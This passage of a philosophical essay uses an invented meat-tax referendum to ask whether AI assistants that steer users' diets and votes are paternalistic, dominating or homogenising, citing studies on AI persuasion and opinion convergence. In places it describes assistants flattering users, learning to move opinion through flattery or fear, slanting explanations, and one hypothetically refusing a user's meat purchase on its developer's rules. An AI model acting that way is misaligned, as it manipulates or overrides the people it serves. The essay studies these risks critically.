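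Defenders can reply that shuffling is also a choice, and that it gives up the 400 lives. That is a serious loss if the estimate is right. But an operator with an aim also has a reason to protect its lean and to strengthen it when people stop responding, while a company that found an accidental lean towards beef would have no such reason.

People also disagree about what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment* lists both health and close relationships, and a family that has cooked beef stew together every Sunday for thirty years may have to trade some of one for the other. The family can decide for itself how to weigh them. An assistant that steers everyone towards flourishing needs a general way to weigh them, and many families would reject it.

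The referendum raises a different problem. Paternalism, roughly, means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Nudging a user towards lentils for the sake of her heart is mildly paternalistic, and most of the benefits and drawbacks fall on her. But suppose the assistant persuades one voter in 200 to switch from opposing the meat tax to supporting it. With 20 million people on each side, 200,000 switch, and the tax passes by 20.2 million votes to 19.8 million. The losing side has to pay it too. Influencing voters to help animals isn't paternalistic towards the voters, because the benefit is meant for the animals.

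### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that an AI should steer people only towards goals they already hold. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own standards. Mill thought a bystander could hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. The health aim fits this condition fairly well. A user who asks how to lower her cholesterol has told the assistant what she wants, and lentils are a reasonable suggestion.

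The animal-welfare aim is harder to defend, since most users have never mentioned animals. The company could say that nearly everyone dislikes cruelty and that it is only helping them act on that. But the company that favours beef could defend its aim in the same way, by saying that nearly everyone wants villages to survive. If an operator may choose which of our goals to promote and how much weight each gets, it can justify almost any aim. A stricter rule would let users tell the assistant which goals to consider. The assistant would then put the lentils first for someone who worries about animals, but might not for a cattle farmer's daughter.

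Defenders can also promise to keep refusal easy. A user who is tired of hearing about her cholesterol could tell the assistant to stop, and the beef stew would still be listed one line down. This works well for health, though the pension study suggests that many people stay with a default even when leaving is easy. It works badly for the referendum, because a farmer can turn off the steering only on his own phone, not for the nearly 40 million other voters.

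A more modest proposal is to steer people only on matters of settled fact, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories. The World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded in 2015 that processed meat causes bowel cancer, and estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk by about 18%. If the lifetime risk is about 5 in 100, eating that much raises it to about 6 in 100. An assistant can state this confidently, but it can't be as confident that a particular person should give up sausages to avoid the extra risk. Official advice also changes. A benevolent assistant in 1985 might have persuaded a whole country to eat fewer eggs, because US dietary guidelines used to recommend at most 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, less than two large eggs contain. The 2015–2020 edition dropped that limit.

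Some facts about animals are settled too, and the evidence that pigs can suffer is strong. But how much their suffering should count against the price of meat, and who should bear the cost of a meat tax, are moral questions. An assistant that kept to settled fact could tell voters what researchers know about pigs, cancer and jobs in cattle-farming villages, but not which of these matters most.

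## Third view: power over opinion must be legitimate, however well it is used

A cattle farmer could agree with every aim the company has published. She may hate to see animals suffer and think people should eat less processed meat, but still object that nobody chose this company to guide the country's opinions. On the third view, her objection stands however many lives the company saves. She is objecting to domination, which means being subject to a power that its holder can use at will, without having to answer for it.

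### The kindly master

In the 1990s the philosopher Philip Pettit helped revive a conception of freedom called republican. One of its standard examples is a slave with a kind master who never interferes, so the slave spends his days much as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because freedom requires more than the absence of interference. The master could change his mind at any time, and nobody would stop him. The slave presumably knows this and tries to keep the master happy.

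*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to social media and online advertising. It uses Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A burglar can interfere with your choices, but not with impunity if the police do their job. A judge can send you to prison, but not at will, because the law and the appeal courts constrain her. Not all interference is objectionable. An alcoholic, for example, may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drinks, especially if he can ask for the key back.

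Pettit also compares a person's choices to doors. Even if every door is open, the person isn't free as long as a doorkeeper can close, jam or conceal one whenever he likes. The company in the case is much like the doorkeeper. The beef stew is now one line below the lentils, but the company could take it off the list tomorrow, and most users would never know it had been there.

### From one servant to an electorate

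Applied to the case, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One party dominates others to the extent that it can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity.
2. By changing one system, the company can interfere with what 40 million voters learn about the meat tax, and could turn a close referendum.
3. It can do this whenever it likes, and the voters have no effective way to make it answer for what it does.
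4. So the company dominates the electorate, even if it never uses this power or uses it only for good.
5. Domination is objectionable in itself, so somebody should limit the power or make the company answerable for it.

Step 2 depends partly on how much an assistant changes opinions in ordinary life, but persuading one voter in 200 would be enough. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes such an ability as very little power over any one person but potentially a great deal over an evenly divided electorate.

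People who think honest persuasion needs no ceiling would question step 2 for another reason: giving a voter reasons isn't interfering with her, any more than lending her a book is. Lazar's definition of power does cover giving reasons, since he says Alice exercises power over Bob even when she changes what he wants by showing him evidence. But he also says that power is everywhere and not necessarily bad, so calling persuasion power doesn't do much to answer the objection. A better answer is that domination depends on what the company could do. The assistant is honest because the company currently wants it to be. The company could have it mention only three of the ten good points against the tax, and voters would have trouble noticing, so they depend on the company's honesty much as the slave depends on the master's kindness.

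Step 3 is a matter of degree. Hamilton argues that states struggle to hold technology companies to account because these companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond. But journalists can investigate a company and parliaments can pass laws, so it rarely has complete impunity. By Pettit's definition, the more effective these checks are, the less the company dominates voters.

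This matters because a new owner can change how a company uses its influence. Lazar recalls that the large online platforms mostly seemed to want to guide people to reliable health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily such intentions can change. If a meat-packing firm bought the company in the case, the beef stew could be at the top of the list within days.

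Some philosophers would say that this example only shows a risk. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, hold that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the master were certain never to interfere, the slave would lose little by being in his power. Since few masters are that reliable, Carter and Kramer often recommend the same checks as republicans, but the two sides disagree about how much a check is worth. If there were only a tiny chance that the company would misuse its power, someone who thinks like Carter might refuse to give up the 400 lives a year to remove that risk, while a republican would still see a serious wrong to be put right.

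The argument may also apply too widely. A popular footballer could decide an evenly split referendum with one interview, and nobody can hold him to account. If that counts as dominating the country, domination is too common to be a serious objection. But the farmers' union can reply to the footballer the same evening, and he has no control over what his fans hear next. The company's assistant talks to voters in private, where the union can't hear what it needs to rebut, and voters also ask the assistant whether the union is right. A newspaper owner with most of a country's readers has power more like the company's than the footballer's, and many people do worry about such owners.

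This also explains why it can be hard to find fault with a single conversation. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) examine how AI is used to gather people's data and target them with messages that change their behaviour. They argue that the usual complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger against the whole structure than against a particular exchange between a system and a person.

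### Quantity rather than eloquence

A company could have this kind of power without an exceptionally persuasive assistant. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, reviews research which suggests that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, and thinks some of the alarm about it is overblown. People are fairly good at noticing when someone doesn't have their interests at heart, so even a very clever machine may struggle to persuade them. McKenna's evidence comes from models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. But McKenna's main worry would remain even if they weren't, because persuasive AI is cheap to use on a mass scale once it exists, and only a handful of companies have the money and skill to build it.

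McKenna describes the result as domination of the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. Ideally, this stock would contain a fair sample of the good arguments on every side. Writing arguments and getting people to read them used to take so much work that no single group could easily supply most of them. If the farmers' union employs ten people who each answer 50 letters a day, it can answer 500 people, while the assistant talks to nearly six million. The case for lentils can therefore become the one most voters know even if it is no better than the union's.

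McKenna argues that good intentions don't remove this problem. A company that promotes only what it sincerely believes still determines how much of the stock each side supplies. Allowing persuasive AI only for true claims wouldn't be enough either. If health officials used it to recommend a new vaccine, people who distrusted the vaccine would deny that the claims were true, and would come to distrust the AI too. In the invented country, the farmers and the company would likewise disagree about whether the assistant was serving a good cause.

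McKenna's scepticism about eloquence weakens the domination argument in one respect. If people are hard to persuade, the company probably couldn't overturn a 70–30 majority. It could decide only close votes, though its power over which arguments people know would last well beyond one referendum.

### What would make the power legitimate

The third view doesn't necessarily require the company to switch the assistant off. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that power exercised through algorithms can be acceptable if the right people use it, in the right way, for justified ends. Good ends alone aren't enough, because any power over others raises objections however well it is used. It can make people less free, place some above others who should be their equals, and keep them from making shared decisions themselves. A benefit as large as 400 lives a year might outweigh these objections, but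 the farmer's complaint would still be unanswered.

Authorisation would partly answer it. Lazar gives an example from the pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps that could trace the contacts of infected people. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but couldn't support the contact tracing that health workers did by hand. Lazar objects that democratic public health authorities should have made that choice, though the companies may have struck the right balance.

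Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, raise a similar problem about the values developers give their systems. Developers often aim for an assistant that follows human intentions, or one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both aims rest on the wrong kind of justification. They want AI to follow principles that emerge from fair processes and meet a standard of public justification. In the case, the cattle farmer and the man with high cholesterol would presumably both have a say in how the assistant talks about food.

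It is tempting to let experts decide instead. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a rule for people who are unsure which moral view is right. It tells them to score each action under each view, multiply the scores by how likely they think each view is, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that buying beef is seriously wrong, which scores −100, and an 80% chance that it is a harmless pleasure, which scores 10. Beef then gets

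0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12.

If lentils score zero on both views, the assistant should recommend lentils. The calculation gives the developer a reason for that recommendation without a vote. But a farmer who thinks the first view has a 5% chance of being right gets a total of +4.5 for beef and would recommend it instead, and the rule doesn't specify whose probabilities to use.

Democratic procedures also have difficulties, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. Somebody has to choose who votes and how, and people can reasonably disagree about that too. If people with very different values accept only the principles they all share, they may have too few to guide an assistant. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation.

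Even a fair vote couldn't authorise every use of the assistant. Telling it to recommend lentils would be similar to a parliament paying for posters about red meat. But if parliament told it to favour the meat tax, the parties in power would be swaying a vote that the public is supposed to decide for itself. British law guards against a version of this problem by barring ministers and government departments from publishing most material about a referendum in the 28 days before it.

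Legitimacy also requires publicity. The company has published its aims, but voters would also need a way to find out that those aims affect the order of the recipes. Lazar takes this requirement from the rule of law, under which people subject to a decision should be able to understand the reasons for it. Complex models make this difficult, because even their developers may not know why a model gave a particular answer.

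People also need a way to contest what the company does. If the farmer thinks an answer about village schools is misleading, someone the company can't overrule should be able to investigate. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that automated rule could even reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will of its own and, unlike a loan officer, won't turn down an applicant out of hunger or pride. But they accept that customers must be able to challenge the bank's algorithm, because otherwise it may pass on the will of the people who made it.

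Finally, there has to be a way to end the power. Voters can dismiss a government that ignores complaints, but they didn't elect the company and can't vote it out.

These requirements also matter in practice. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that arrangements for coordinating people work only as long as people accept them, and that their legitimacy erodes when important decisions bypass public deliberation. The farmer might pay a tax she had voted against if she thought the vote was fair. If she later learned how the company had influenced the result, she and her neighbours might be less willing to pay.

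### Users who can leave

The company could reply that it has no power over anyone in the relevant sense, because users can close the app. Steingrüber and Baum give the most careful version of this reply. They distinguish authority, the standing to issue commands that give people real reasons to act, from coercion, which restricts people's freedom to act as they want. A teacher, for example, has authority over her pupils. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't command anyone, so Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more serious worry. A self-driving car that refuses to go above a certain speed restricts its passenger in this way without giving him any order.

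In one example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer has given it moral rules against doing so, and the user has to put up with values she doesn't share. Steingrüber and Baum argue that nobody is coercing her as long as she can easily use another assistant or buy the meat herself, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce a shopper who can go elsewhere. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, so that doing without it is very hard, the people who set its rules are coercing her, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling her bank account.

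This seems right about supper. The assistant in the case doesn't refuse anything, and a user who is tired of lentils can open a cookbook. Leaving the assistant altogether would be harder. Every voter relies on it for tax forms as well as supper, so for some tasks it may well be the kind of standard Steingrüber and Baum have in mind. A user would also have to notice the assistant's lean before it could give her a reason to leave.

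The tax can still pass if the farmer notices the steering and deletes the app, or if she only switches the steering off on her own phone. Children who will grow up in the cattle villages can't opt out, because they never had an account. Steingrüber and Baum's argument concerns what an AI does to its users, so it doesn't address these people's objections.

It would be odd to say that the company had coerced them, though, because the electorate passed the tax and every voter was free to reject it. The farmer can object that the company has so much more influence than she does over a decision that binds them both. Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, warns that filtering and targeting can polarise an electorate and make it harder for a society to deliberate. Christiano also sees a threat to political equality, because some people have the means to use these techniques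 and the sophistication to resist them, while others are vulnerable. The head of the company has one vote, as the farmer does, but he can also change the answer that millions of people get when they ask about the tax.

Rich donors and columnists also have more influence than most citizens. Someone who holds the third view can accept the comparison with AI and favour limits on donations for the same reason.

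Competition would help with both problems. Steingrüber and Baum note that if several assistants with different values were always available, no user would have to accept one developer's rules. And if half the country used the assistant that lists beef first and the other half used a competitor's, neither company could easily swing the referendum on its own. But McKenna points out that few companies can build such systems. Voters would also have no more say over two companies than over one.

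### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

Lazar's standards are hard to apply to millions of private conversations. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to make part of the problem measurable by comparing AI influence with the deliberative poll, a process that many people would regard as fair. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again to see how their opinions have changed.

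This standard is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. A farmer and a vegetarian who disagree about the meat tax might both accept that a well-run deliberative poll is a fair way to change someone's mind. Participants hear from people who disagree with them, tend to learn something, and can change their minds for reasons they recognise as good.

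Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the behaviour of chatbots. In a new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on some of these proposals before and after talking to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters of these participants discussed the proposals with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. The control group was needed because half the topics concerned chatbots, and simply using one might have changed people's views about them.

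The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. They encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner, and the discussions lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of these participants said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions.

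For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change after talking to an AI with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained more support through deliberation also tended to gain more after AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable or accurate than others.

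However, the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. Deliberative polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points (*p* = 0.02). After the AI conversations the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In an analysis they had planned, the overall spread of opinions also shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the AI conversations, though the growth wasn't clearly different from that in the control group (*p* = 0.07).

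Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't confirm this. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in a deliberative poll spend hours in a room with Republicans and may come to like some of them, while people in the AI conversations talk only to a model.

### The right result by the wrong route

If an assistant moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, a developer might want to train it to do so more reliably. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target. An AI could produce the same change of opinion without helping people to think. If deliberation raised support for wind power by half a point, for example, a model rewarded for producing the same rise could learn to do it with flattery or fear. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that an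 AI might sometimes do better than a deliberative poll, for instance by telling people something important that the poll's participants never heard. Training the model to match the poll would then penalise it for being more informative.

The polls aren't a perfect standard either. Experts choose the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias. Results also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. All the data come from the United States, and people from other political traditions might not accept this form of deliberation as the standard for good influence.

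Even a perfect match wouldn't make the AI's influence legitimate. Suppose a man fills in his sister's postal ballot without asking her, and marks it as she would have done. The count is the same as if she had voted, but she has lost her vote. Similarly, an assistant might move the country to the view of the meat tax that voters would have reached after a month of careful discussion, without their having questioned the experts or listened to the cattle farmers. The company would, at most, have met Lazar's demand for justified ends, and nobody would have authorised it to do this.

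Such a comparison is still useful as a warning. If the assistant moved voters towards the meat tax and a deliberative poll moved them away from it, somebody should find out why. Hewitt and colleagues think such a difference would be especially worrying if it benefited the company that made the model. Voters learn less from a good score, because it describes the assistant on the day of the test and the company could retrain it a week later.

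## Fourth view: the danger is that everyone is moved the same way

Suppose the company gives in to its critics and becomes a cooperative owned by its 40 million users, who elect the board, can read the assistant's instructions at any time, and can take complaints to an independent ombudsman. They have voted to keep the lentils at the top of the list. Nobody is deceiving them or has power over them that they can't take back. A pluralist would still object that the whole country gets its recipes from one source.

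The objection is to correlated influence, and it applies even when the adviser is honest, accountable and usually right.

### What variety is for

Mill thought that rival opinions usually each contain part of the truth, so a society that hears only one of them misses some of the truth, even if it hears the better one. He also wanted people to try different ways of living, so that others could see how they turned out. For example, many Americans ignored the old advice to limit cholesterol, so researchers could compare them with people who ate fewer eggs. If an assistant had talked everyone out of eating eggs, researchers could not have made that comparison. Mill feared custom and public opinion at least as much as censorship, and custom can make people alike without anyone planning it.

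John Rawls gave a different reason to expect and respect variety in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people will go on disagreeing about what makes a good life, even if they are all reasonable, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. He concluded that only oppressive state power could keep a whole society committed to one view of the good life. An AI assistant might gradually lead people to one view without oppressing anyone, a possibility Rawls wasn't considering. If it can, free discussion may not be enough to preserve different views.

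Mill's argument weakens as the adviser becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to find. Rawls's argument doesn't depend on the adviser making mistakes, because even a perfectly informed adviser couldn't look up how to weigh a family's Sunday stew against the life of a cow.

### A thousand advisers or one

Suppose voters want to know whether the meat tax would close village schools, and each adviser has a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong. In one country, 1,000 advisers serve 40,000 voters each and make their mistakes independently. In another, a single assistant serves everybody. Voters in both countries believe what their adviser tells them.

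| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of voters misled | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody is misled | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ | 90% |
| Chance that most voters are misled | less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 10% |
| Chance that everyone is misled | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10% |

A voter's own chance of believing something false is the same in both countries, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. The thousand advisers nearly always mislead about four million people, but those people have neighbours who heard something else, and the majority votes on correct information. The shared assistant has the advantage of misleading nobody nine times out of ten, but when it is wrong, everyone a voter might ask has heard the same mistake, and the whole electorate votes on it.

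Real advisers are rarely fully independent. Suppose all 1,000 learned from much the same text, and 5% of the time that text misleads them all. The rest of the time, each errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so each is still wrong 10% of the time overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.1). The chance that they all err together is now 5%, and it would be the same with a million advisers. Competition between companies therefore helps only to the extent that their models make different mistakes.

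People who share an adviser may also get worse at catching its mistakes. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital system in which AI becomes standard for reading scans. Junior radiologists learn from the AI's annotations, senior ones get out of practice, and the doctors catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The AI then learns from the diagnoses the doctors have confirmed. In this way, the doctors' opinions can gradually stop being independent of the AI's.

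### Hearing our own opinions back

A shared mistake need not last. It is more worrying if it leads to lock-in, where values or beliefs become so entrenched that later generations can't readily revise them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this could happen when an AI learns from the people it advises. For example, a voter might suspect that the tax will close schools. The assistant learns this suspicion from her and others like her, and repeats it when she asks. She takes the answer for independent evidence and becomes more confident, and the assistant then learns from her confidence.

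In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations of it and also hears the AI's estimate, which draws on everyone's beliefs. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief compared with its own, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1,

the group almost certainly ends up confident in a wrong answer. At or below 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to go wrong, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

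An AI that learns from 40 million users would presumably give each of them very little weight, so having that many users may not make the condition easy to meet. If the weights it gives to all users add up to 1, the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out forces that Qiu and colleagues think could counteract this, such as fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gets from sources other than its users.

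They also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that got its opinions from the group. On all four topics, opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. This shows that the feedback loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations. But a real cattle farmer, unlike a language model playing one, would have their own experience to weigh against what the authority told them.

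### Deciding for people who come later

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis described an extreme version of lock-in. He imagined "conditioners", planners with enough scientific skill to choose the values of everyone who came after them. Lewis thought this would be the power of some people over others, especially those not yet born, even if people called it humanity's power over nature. He worried that even conditioners who weren't cruel would have only their own impulses to guide them, because they would have stepped outside the moral tradition they meant to redesign.

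The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects part of this argument in his essay *On the Abolition of Man* (2024). He argues that someone who doubts there are objective values can still care about other people and refuse to brainwash them. But Lewis's question about how far one generation may shape another doesn't depend on his own view of morality. Parents shape their children's values without asking, and we don't usually think of them as conditioners. One reason may be that a country's children have millions of different parents, and many of them grow up to argue with theirs. A single assistant that helps all of those children with their homework would be closer to what Lewis had in mind.

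In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes described a more gradual route. An assistant answers everyday questions correctly, and people can check those answers, so they come to trust it on questions where they can't check and let it filter their news. A voter whose tax refund arrived as the assistant predicted may well believe what it says about the meat tax. Barnes thought that even developers who took great care to make an assistant truthful would find it hard to avoid locking in existing biases and assumptions. Training on customers' approval could make this worse, because it rewards an assistant for telling people what they want to hear.

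She also worried that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AI systems might limit themselves and their children to material that matches their own ideology. A country divided like this would still have many different views, but its people would hardly ever hear the criticism that makes variety useful.

Barnes was unsure how seriously to take these risks. She guessed that persuasion posed about a tenth as large a threat as more standard alignment failures, and she thought most earlier fears of a decline in public reasoning had been mistaken.

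In the past, values often changed because the people who held them died and their children saw things differently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could allow institutions and values to last far longer. An institution built around AI systems that don't age and can be copied exactly could go on enforcing its founders' aims long after their deaths. A meat tax is easier to undo because parliament can repeal it, but the people who might want to repeal it in thirty years may have learned what they think about animals from the same assistant.

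### When agreement is progress

Most of us are glad that hardly anyone still defends slavery, and wouldn't want more people to defend it just to have a wider range of opinion. If the company is right about animals, the pluralist seems to be asking some people to stay wrong for everyone else's benefit, while pigs continue to suffer.

Mill accepted much of this. He expected undisputed truths to become more numerous as humanity improved, and thought one could almost measure human well-being by their number. But he thought people forget the reasons for a belief once nobody challenges it, and wanted teachers to find some substitute for real opponents.

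A pluralist can say that they object to agreement that people couldn't undo if the reasons changed. Suppose good evidence appeared that a sausage a week is harmless. In the country with a thousand advisers, some would report it early and the others would have to respond. In the country with one adviser, most voters would hear about it only when that adviser changed its answer. Campaigners against slavery, by contrast, had to win over people who disagreed with them, and anyone can still read what both sides said.

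Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, and an adviser is right nine times out of ten. The odds that its answer is correct are 9 to 1. If three independent, equally accurate advisers give the same answer, the odds rise to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the three are copies of one adviser, the odds stay at 9 to 1, though a voter who consulted all three would probably feel much more confident. So even someone who wants society to converge on the truth has a reason to keep some advisers independent.

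Keeping questions open can also do harm. If the lean towards lentils really saves 400 lives a year, a country that gives it up for the sake of debate loses those lives for as long as the debate lasts. Most people also want to entrench some conclusions, such as the bans on torture in many countries' constitutions. A pluralist can accept a few of these. But earlier generations were also sure of things that we are glad they couldn't make permanent, so it seems wise to entrench few conclusions, and none about the proper diet.

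### Do different models answer alike?

If rival assistants give different answers, a country can protect itself by using several of them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether the answers differ enough in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

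Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think these results look stronger than they are, as they explain in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1 to 0.2, but they now describe this as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. That leaves some similarity to explain, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

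Nobody has a good human comparison either. The river appeared in 90% of the original models' answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could check, and in about 80% of answers from newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might do so just as often if a researcher asked them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human answers from the internet, but left it out because they suspected AI had written most of them. They also found that simply rewording the prompt, such as by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers measurably more varied but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

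It matters much more if a country's AI assistants all lean the same way on questions that people vote on than if they all use the same metaphor. The country loses very little if, for example, they all compare time to a river.

### How small edits can add up

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute. They gave nine models from five families short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the model rewrote it.

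All the models shifted texts in particular directions, for example towards gun control and away from atheism, and models from different families mostly shifted them the same way. The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, so a shift towards feminism meant that supporters' posts became stronger or opponents' posts became milder. An author could easily accept such a change as better writing.

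It isn't clear how much of this is political. Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to make posts sound more positive. That might roughly cancel out in an election between two candidates, but in a referendum a warmer tone could help whichever side is proposing something. The models' stated opinions don't settle the question, because they were only moderately correlated with the direction of the models' edits (*r* = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but made posts less favourable.

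Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what such edits could do to people who influence one another. They adapted a standard model in which each person's opinion at each step is a mixture of their original opinion and what they see others expressing:

new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average edited opinion of contacts.

Here *s* is stubbornness. In the simplest version, each edit moves an opinion a fraction *p* of the way towards the AI's own preferred point. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn, and receives as much influence as they exert, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of edits multiplied by

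(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*).

Suppose the voters in the case also use the assistant to polish their posts about the meat tax. Their average opinion is 0.5, the assistant's preferred point is 0.8, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way there, so one round of edits shifts the average post by 0.03. Readers adopt some of that shift, write their next posts from their new position, and have those edited too. If *s* is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, and average opinion eventually rises by almost 0.09. If *s* is 0.6, the population is more stubborn and the multiplier is only about 0.6, so average opinion rises by about 0.02, less than the shift from one round of edits.

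Simulations on real social networks gave similar results. On a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used Gemma 3 to edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect of the edits. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal, as in a close referendum, and the edits favoured the slightly smaller one.

However, the simulations involved no real people. The simulated users who had the AI accepted every edit, and their contacts took every edited post as the author's real opinion. Real users may reject edits that don't sound like them, and readers who notice the assistant's style may discount posts it edited. The simulations show how far opinion would move if people influenced each other as the model assumes. Testing that assumption would require an experiment on a real platform.

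### One instruction in Grok

A platform can also introduce a slant that reaches all its users. On X, users can press "Explain this post" to have Grok, an AI model, give background on someone else's post. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to get explanations of 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion. They then had another AI model classify the 1,170 claims Grok made.

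When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed it up and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims backed it up and only 4% opposed it. Removing the four guidelines in Grok's instructions one at a time showed that the imbalance came mainly from the guideline to give truthful insights while "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither the difference in support nor the difference in opposition was statistically significant.

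The posts were from 2016 and covered a single topic, so Grok may behave differently elsewhere. But the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and somebody could have written it to give readers a wider range of views. Instead, because it applied to everyone who pressed the button, it seems to have pushed them all in a similar direction. When Gemma edited posts about abortion, by contrast, it moved them towards abortion rights, so companies can make their assistants lean differently even if the models learned from much the same text.

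### From similar answers to similar writing

Some evidence suggests that people's writing is becoming more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies which found that style has become less varied on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals. College application essays written by AI vary less than those by people, and resemble the essays of wealthier applicants. Sourati and colleagues attribute this partly to how language models are trained. Learning to predict the next piece of text favours common phrases over rare ones, and training on people's ratings can reduce variety further. The researchers expect the effect to reinforce itself as people adopt the models' phrases in their own writing.

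They also warn in their review that people's perspectives and reasoning may become more alike. The review is an opinion paper published in 2026, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, and this part of it is more a prediction than a finding. A cattle farmer who has an AI assistant polish her letter to the newspaper against a tax may end up sounding like everyone else on the letters page and still oppose the tax as firmly as ever. Similar writing could still matter, because if every letter has the same smooth tone, readers lose some of the clues to who has worked with cattle.

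### Whether beliefs are converging

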